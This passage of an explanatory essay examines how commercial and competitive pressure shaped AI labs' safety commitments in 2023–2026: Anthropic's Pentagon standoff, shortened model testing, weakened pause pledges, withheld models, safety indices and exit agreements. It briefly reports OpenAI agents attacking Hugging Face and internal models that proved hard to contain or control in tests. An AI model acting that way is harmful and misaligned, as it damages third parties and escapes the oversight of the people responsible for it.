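Anthropic's smaller shareholders disagreed about its standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six investors for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about what America's adversaries were building. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the publicity to outweigh the lost contracts, and said Amodei had done the right thing either way.

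Some investors pressed Anthropic to settle, but mostly in a way that avoided the designation. Reuters, Albergotti and Mathews do not report that any investor threatened to withhold money or computing capacity, or asked for Amodei's removal. Private threats could have gone unreported, though a shareholder trying to change Anthropic's mind would have had reason to tell journalists.

Some investors also told Reuters that if Amodei appeared to give in, he would alienate a core group of employees and the consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. Claude had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Anthropic's projected annual revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, although much of that growth must have come before the dispute became public.

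OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement, and the State Department switched from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Five days later, an OpenAI policy official said the company had the same red lines as Anthropic and was trying to get the designation removed. The companies disagreed about how much protection such wording gave. Anthropic had insisted on explicit exceptions in its contract, while Altman stressed that the Pentagon already reflected the same principles in law and policy.

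#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, a narrower ban than Hegseth first described.

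The appeals court's reasoning matters for safety beyond this contract. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Developers routinely train models to refuse certain requests, and under this ruling a developer's ability to do so can itself count as a reason to exclude it from government work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

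Amodei's refusal looked dangerous in February, but Anthropic kept its investors' support. Amazon bought more shares in April, and the company's valuation more than doubled between February and early June. It went public in November, two months after the adverse appeals ruling. Rapid growth probably explains most of this, since investors tend to forgive a company whose sales are multiplying. They might have been much less patient if sales had been flat.

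### Where the pressure came from

| | DeepMind, 2014–2021 | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Google owned every share and could refuse a new structure | Directors dismissed Altman; investors had no vote | No shareholder vote reported |
| Contracts | The ethics agreement covered only future AGI | Microsoft supplied the computers and held a technology licence | The Pentagon cancelled its business and restricted its suppliers |
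| Staff | Loyal to the founders, but made no collective threat to leave | Nearly all threatened to leave | Investors expected them to object if Amodei yielded |
| Customers | Google was the main one | Microsoft's customers wanted continuity | The Pentagon pushed for looser limits; consumers rewarded the refusal |
| Result | Google refused independence | The board reinstated Altman | Anthropic kept its limits and lost defence work |

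Votes decided the outcome only at DeepMind, where one shareholder held all of them. At OpenAI, the people who held the votes lost the dispute, and at Anthropic nobody seems to have tried to use theirs. These cases fit the law review chapter's warning about "superstakeholders" better than the more familiar worry about shareholders' votes. Microsoft had power in 2023 because it could offer computers and jobs, and the employees had power because OpenAI could not replace them.

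The Anthropic case complicates the claim that employees with shares will side with growth. In March 2026 Anthropic was arranging for its employees to sell shares, as OpenAI had been in November 2023. A long fight with the government could have lowered the price or stopped the sale, but investors still saw the staff as a reason for Amodei to stand firm. The investors may have misjudged the staff. The danger to employees' savings was also less immediate than at OpenAI, which might have stopped functioning within days. Still, workers with a lot of money at stake seem to have pushed in opposite directions at the two companies, probably because they had joined for different purposes and were defending their own leaders in both cases.

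That loyalty may be the main reason the two outcomes differed. Amodei's co-founders, staff and many customers agreed with him, so investors who preferred a compromise had no allies inside the company. OpenAI's directors were in conflict with the chief executive, most of the staff and the main supplier. If Anthropic's trustees ever order a delay that Amodei and the employees oppose, their position will be much closer to that of OpenAI's board in 2023 than to Amodei's in 2026.

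## How commercial pressure shows in testing, safety policies and release decisions

Open fights over control are rare, so if commercial pressure weakens safety, it probably does so mostly through routine decisions, such as how many chips safety researchers get or how many days testers have with a new model. Reporters and the companies have published the dates of many of these decisions, so readers can check whether safeguards weakened when more money or market share was at stake.

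### OpenAI's 20% promise and shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Because the promise covered only compute secured by mid-2023, the team's share of the total would shrink each time OpenAI bought more chips. Spread evenly, the promised compute came to 5% of the 2023 amount each year.

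Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI has not published figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. They also can't tell whether pressure from investors or from rivals was to blame, because OpenAI needed new products both to attract money and to stay ahead of Google.

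OpenAI's safety testing also got shorter. The company said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that staff had done the main safety tests of GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company had not cut corners. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to test a new model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

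OpenAI credited automated tests with speeding up testing, which is partly fair. A company that releases small improvements every few weeks doesn't need six months to test each one. But automated tests mostly detect dangers that somebody has already thought of, and a week is too short to find the kind of problem that took skilled people two months to find in GPT-4.

Rivals seem to have influenced launch dates more than investors did. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 attracted a surge of interest. *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that staff had eight weeks to redouble their efforts on OpenAI's models and had to delay work on advertising and online shopping. An investor who cared mainly about next year's revenue would probably not have postponed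 advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. Its head of applications said the extra resources had brought the launch forward, but denied that it was a response to Gemini. Altman expected to declare code reds once or twice a year "for a long time". These events don't show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less than it had planned.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a promise to pause if necessary. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely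 to defeat. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

| Version | On pausing | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards are not ready | Dangerous models elsewhere do not make Anthropic's acceptable; exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
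| October 2024 to May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Since February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (its safety recommendations for the whole industry) | Promises to delay in only two situations, both defined by what competitors do |

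In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". The second version omitted that promise from its list of governance commitments. The company instead committed to prepare procedures for a pause and to warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen.

Anthropic could probably keep the old promise more easily now than when it was made. Its cash and the proceeds of its share sales total about $249 billion, more than three times its computing and infrastructure commitments for the next year, and it could continue selling its existing models while it paused training. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because most of its commitments fall due after the next year.

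Anthropic introduced its competitor exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its safety policy. It reasoned that if another developer had already created a danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards. If it did lower them, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. A year earlier, Anthropic had ruled out this kind of reasoning in another footnote, because it might lead to a "race to the bottom".

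In May 2025 Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse one by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard shortly before having to meet it.

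#### What replaced the promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

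The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) promises delays only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions before proceeding.

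Neither promise applies when a rival with weaker safeguards is close behind or ahead. That is probably the most likely case, and the one in which commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but nobody could hold the company to that.

The July revision also made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic would not treat its models as having reached it if AI tools were doing much of the research but other sources of progress were declining, so that the overall pace stayed the same. This applies even if progress would have been far slower without the models. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define.

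Some parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. However, the board can change the policy itself after only consulting the trustees.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Anthropic had from the start reserved the right to revise the policy, and the 2024 footnote was public. Still, a promise to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it once keeping it starts to look expensive.

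Anthropic loosened its safety commitments in the same month that it raised about $30 billion, which fits the prediction that companies do this around funding rounds. But it raises money so often that almost any revision would fall near a round. The revision dropped Anthropic's promise to hold back even if that meant falling behind its rivals. Yet two days later, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, accepting considerable commercial risk to keep the company's limits on weapons and surveillance.

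### Exceptions for what competitors do

Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted competitor exceptions within six months of Anthropic. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind committed to pausing development or release, or taking other protective steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework might depend on whether organisations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

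OpenAI added a similar exception that April in a new version of its Preparedness Framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk really had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. As written, this is the most demanding of the three exceptions, although OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

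The three companies had very different owners but adopted much the same exception, which is some of the best evidence that rivalry matters more than ownership. The sequence is also relevant to the claim that good practice spreads from Anthropic, because its rivals followed it both when it published a safety framework and when it gave itself room to lower its safeguards. They may have been copying Anthropic or reacting to the same competition.

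The retreat has continued since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly assessment, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The same four companies also gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Meanwhile, they published longer and more detailed safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. If outside money weakens safety, we would expect companies to keep commitments that barely affect their business and drop those that would limit it, but fear of rivals alone would have the same effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments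 had a durable replacement.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

Companies held some models back in 2026, sometimes at a cost. In the spring, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser and could write working attacks for under $50 each. In June, it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

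Fable 5 was held back again within days, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. The company could not restore access for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). The government imposed these delays on two of the leading competitors within a couple of months, so neither company lost ground to a rival by choosing to wait.

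OpenAI voluntarily slowed down in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before and its researchers had found that another unreleased model, Astra, might be capable of more advanced cyberattacks. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), which draws on Altman's interview with TIME, reports that the company froze some experiments, paused a major training run and made Astra's release depend on new safety checks. Altman told the magazine that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum".

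OpenAI paused even though it had good commercial reasons to keep going. Altman admitted that it had fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, and several senior executives had just left OpenAI. The pause suggests that investors and rivals don't always get their way, but caution was also partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, and a second one could have brought lawsuits or government restrictions.

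The delay also seems to have been short. Mowshowitz names Astra among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, which ended about five weeks after the interview. If customers were already switching to Astra by then, the new checks delayed it by a few weeks at most. OpenAI showed that it could pause briefly after a serious accident, but holding back a profitable model for months without such an accident would be much harder.

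### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September Altman ruled out a share listing in 2026. Given everything happening with safety, he told Fortune, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public." In the same interview, he explained that OpenAI had kept its complicated structure so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He was glad to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He was in effect admitting that public shareholders could make caution harder.

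A less flattering explanation is that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing for that reason. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* summarises the account, which came from three people involved in the discussions. Advisers had given him a choice between waiting until 2027 for the full trillion and listing sooner for less, and he called anything lower a "nonstarter". Technology shares were volatile, and SpaceX shares had fallen from a high of $202 to $153 within weeks of the company's listing. Reuters had reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's finance chief was already considering 2027.

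The order of events favours the second explanation, because OpenAI was already inclined to wait before the Hugging Face attack and the safety fears of September. Safety concerns may have turned a likely delay into a firm one. Altman's decision would be much stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI had been able to get its trillion-dollar valuation in 2026 and had turned it down.

The postponement shows that a large investor could not hurry OpenAI. SoftBank had been counting on a quick listing, and its shares fell 13% in a day on the June report. The delay also put off Amazon's conditional $35 billion, unless OpenAI reached the alternative technological milestone first. But investors as a group might gain from a later listing at a higher price, so the delay does not show that OpenAI put safety ahead of their interests.

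### Anthropic's proposal to slow down together

Anthropic responded to the same fears by asking everyone to slow down at once. In June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should make the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He acknowledged that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and said progress would still seem fast even with the slowdown.

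Amodei's plan requires Anthropic to do little on its own. The company has promised to give outside evaluators access regardless of what its rivals do. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the rest of the plan has to apply across the industry. In November Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily towards them.

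The position is consistent with the reasoning in the company's safety policy, and it has some merit. If Anthropic stopped alone, customers could move to OpenAI or Google within days, and the most capable models would still exist. But a company can also use this argument as an excuse, because nobody can prove that it would have slowed down if the others had agreed. The Future of Life Institute complains that the companies' mid-2026 calls for a pause all depended on several developers in several countries, including China, stopping together on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

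Another reason Karpf is suspicious is that Anthropic made its appeal while it was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors it could compete for more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. An industry-wide slowdown would help whichever company was leading when it began. The proposal may still be sincere, but it would be more persuasive if Anthropic accepted terms that let its rivals catch up.

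On 24 November 2026, the month Anthropic went public, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

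A company that withholds a model from customers gives up sales, but it can still use the model to write code and do research, and so pull further ahead. Withholding release is therefore a smaller sacrifice than it looks, and may even suit a company that expects its main advantage to come from AI that improves AI. Stopping training would be a much larger one. If the report is accurate, the models are also an early test of Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary", now that public shareholders are watching.

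### Safety scores by type of owner

The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison of companies with different kinds of owner. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. It relied mainly on published documents and press reports, and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

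| Company | Owners in June 2026 | Country | Score | Grade | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, funds and strategic investors | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Non-profit control, outside investors | US | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | UK and US | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Public shareholders, founder control | US | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Public shareholders | China | 0.88 | D- | D |
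| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | China | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | SpaceX | US | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Founder | China | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | Founders and outside investors | France | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

A company's type of owner predicts little about its score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all depend on outside investors, but the first two rank highest and Mistral ranks last. Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all belong to larger companies, and their scores range from 0.65 to 2.01. The three investor-funded companies score 0.58 higher on average than the three subsidiaries, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is four times as large.

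Google DeepMind and DeepSeek score lower than Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas the reverse would be expected if investors' terms were the main cause of weak safety. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the scores partly measure how much a company publishes. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to take official statements as true. The five companies that returned the questionnaire (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have the five highest scores.

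The two leaders are also the two public benefit corporations. Part of their advantage could be circular, since reviewers consider legal structure when they grade governance. But leaving out the governance grades hardly changes the order. None of the nine companies scores above a D+ on existential safety.

The institute also has connections to the companies it ranks. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and keeps their individual grades confidential. The report criticises Anthropic for withdrawing its pledge to pause and urges the company to restore it, so the results do not look like simple favouritism.

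#### Why nine companies are too few

The effect of ownership is hard to separate from other factors that could affect safety. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they had investors and designed its trust because of that worry, so their beliefs may explain both the structure and the high score. Google DeepMind had a long tradition of safety research and a very rich parent company. All three Chinese companies score below 1, but they work under different laws and have different disclosure habits. Even if four factors (outside investors, worried founders, large size and Chinese headquarters) were each recorded only as yes or no, there would be sixteen possible combinations and only nine companies.

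Changes within one company are more informative than differences between companies, because a company's founders and country usually stay the same. SpaceX absorbed xAI in early 2026, and xAI's grade fell from D to F, but it is hard to attribute the drop to the change in ownership. Elon Musk controlled xAI before and after the deal. In 2026 xAI also failed to return the institute's questionnaire for the first time, so its practices may have worsened, or it may simply have disclosed less.

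Anthropic's listing offers a better test. Researchers would need to know, for each major model, how many days testers had with the final version, how much computing power safety teams received, and how often a safety concern delayed the release. They could then compare how these measures changed after November 2026 at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind, whose ownership stayed the same. If, to take an invented example, average testing time fell from 40 days to 25 at Anthropic and from 40 to 35 at Google DeepMind, the extra ten days lost at Anthropic would be a first estimate of the listing's effect, because both companies would have faced the same competition.

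The same records could help distinguish between pressure from investors and pressure from rivals. Rivalry is probably the main cause if companies mostly cut testing in the weeks after a competitor's launch, while investors are the more likely cause if the cuts come before funding rounds and quarterly results. Companies do not publish these dates consistently, but evaluators working inside the companies could collect them. OpenAI would provide a second case if it goes public in 2027 and someone starts keeping the records before then.

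## What companies keep secret and why

AI companies keep information secret for three reasons. A company may withhold technical methods so that rivals cannot copy them. It may withhold dangerous details, such as a way around a model's safeguards, so that nobody can misuse them. It may also keep a safety problem secret because the news would embarrass it, frighten customers or help someone sue.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the company would show the information to an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement. Such an expert is unlikely to build a rival model or a weapon, so a company that fears only competition and misuse can usually agree. A refusal doesn't prove that the company is hiding a problem, since experts change jobs and some secrets are worth billions, but it needs a better explanation. It also helps to ask how long the information will stay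 sensitive, because rivals often work out a training method within a year or so, while instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous much longer.

### The two reasons OpenAI gave for GPT-4

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but did not explain which reason applied to which omission.

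That week, Ilya Sutskever told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that OpenAI was secretive mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm. But in an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and defended the move to secrecy by pointing to the power of future AI.

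By Sutskever's own account, competition was OpenAI's reason for secrecy at the time, and safety was a reason for the future. People who would object to a charity's laboratory keeping trade secrets may accept the same secrecy if they think it prevents a catastrophe. Safety was also a weak reason for several of the omissions. A detailed training recipe could in theory help someone build a dangerous model, but in 2023 only a few organisations had enough chips to use one, and most of those were competitors. Kahn notes that OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's carbon footprint, which would not help a terrorist but might let a rival estimate the computing power used.

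OpenAI still published a long account of GPT-4's dangers with the report, covering disinformation, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons, among other things. But secrecy about methods can make safety harder to judge. If outsiders don't know what data a company used to train a model, they can't tell whether the model passed a safety test because it is safe or because the test was in that data.

### Fewer papers, and weights that come and go

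In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work on generative AI. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the new rules particularly affected research that might reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

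A six-month embargo makes sense for a technique because it gives Google time to use the idea before anyone else does. It makes much less sense for a weakness in Gemini, because customers, regulators and safety researchers gain more from learning about it than rivals do. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked such work, and said it gave the affected company time to fix a flaw before publishing.

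Meta has twice changed its policy on releasing model weights. From February 2023 it released the weights of its Llama models, which anyone could download and modify. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model in a year, without releasing the weights, a change that *Life After Llama* called a pivot. Four months later Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, 2026, in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). In October the company released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

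Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, so a change of owner cannot explain either reversal, but Meta's position in the race may. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open release partly to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern across the industry: on 1 September the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were closed, and the next four were open or their developers had promised to open them. A company that is behind has fewer secrets worth keeping and more to gain from outside developers. Yet when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

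Open weights let outsiders test a model without asking its maker, which makes some safety problems harder to hide. They also let anyone try to strip out the safeguards, and the company can't recall the weights once they are released. But the weights reveal little about how the company built the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was assembled.

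### How transparent the companies are

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored AI companies' openness three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores thirteen developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these questions, 34 are about the resources that went into a model, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with help from an AI agent that searched public documents. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

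| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 2025 fall in scores overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers kept only nine of the previous questions unchanged and made many of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to write a report, down from 74%, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) names Anthropic and Mistral among those that stopped doing so. But the stricter questions applied to every company, and Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost two. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points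 to changes in what companies published. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers complained.

The companies disclosed least about their training data, meeting 15% of the criteria on its size and content. They did little better on how people use the models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effects after release (29%). Wan and colleagues attribute some of the secrecy about data to copyright lawsuits, a reason OpenAI had not mentioned in its GPT-4 report. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its models.

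Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. An obvious reason for the difference is that good capability scores help sell a model. Only three reported how well their safeguards worked.

Secrecy about methods and secrecy about danger do not always go together, as the percentage of criteria each company met in three areas shows:

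| Company | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing that counted about computing power but were the most open of the six companies about risks. DeepSeek and Meta, which released the weights of the models in question, disclosed much less about them. This fits the idea that a company can guard its methods closely and still be fairly candid about safety. However, one of the questions on computing power, how a company divides its chips among its teams, does matter for safety. An answer from OpenAI would have helped to show how far it fell short of its promise to the superalignment team.

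IBM scored 95 on the index, so a commercial company can disclose almost everything on the list. But the model it described cost about $10 million to build, and IBM was not competing to build the most capable models. The index also measures whether a company answers a question, not whether its answer is true, and a company has nothing to disclose about a danger it never looked for.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

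People who leave a company can reveal what its official documents omit. OpenAI used pay to discourage this. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. These units vest once an employee has stayed long enough to earn them, and employers don't normally take back vested pay. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's documents allowed the company to take back vested units.

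Employees leaving OpenAI had 60 days to sign a general release of claims or risk losing their vested units. The release came with a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and they could not tell anyone they had made it. OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff by limiting their ability to sell units. Because the company was private, employees could usually sell only in sales it organised, and it could exclude former staff from these, so people who kept their units might have been unable to sell them.

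Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement when he left. He expected to lose about $1.7 million by refusing, which he estimated was 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat could still discourage people from speaking out. A departing employee with the same holding who saw a 10% chance of losing it by speaking out would face an expected loss of $170,000, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

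Altman also said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause, told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Soon afterwards it said it would let former employees take part in share sales on the same terms as current staff. Former employees still had to protect the company's confidential information, so they might not be free to share evidence when they criticised its safety work.

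Kokotajlo then gave the New York Times an example of what such silence could hide. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied the claim, then confirmed it.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included promises not to criticise the company. That October it committed in its safety policy not to let such terms stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic's stock market listing weakens the other source of pressure too, because former employees can sell ordinary shares freely once any initial restrictions end. OpenAI's employees still depend mostly on sales that the company arranges.

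### Whistleblower law in California and Europe

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses that objection. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026.

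| | California's SB 53 | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and shareholders |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of the AI Act and certain other EU laws |
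| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority |
| Going to the press | Not covered | Covered mainly if authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent |
| Agreements to stay silent | Companies cannot use them to prevent a protected report | Workers cannot sign away their rights |

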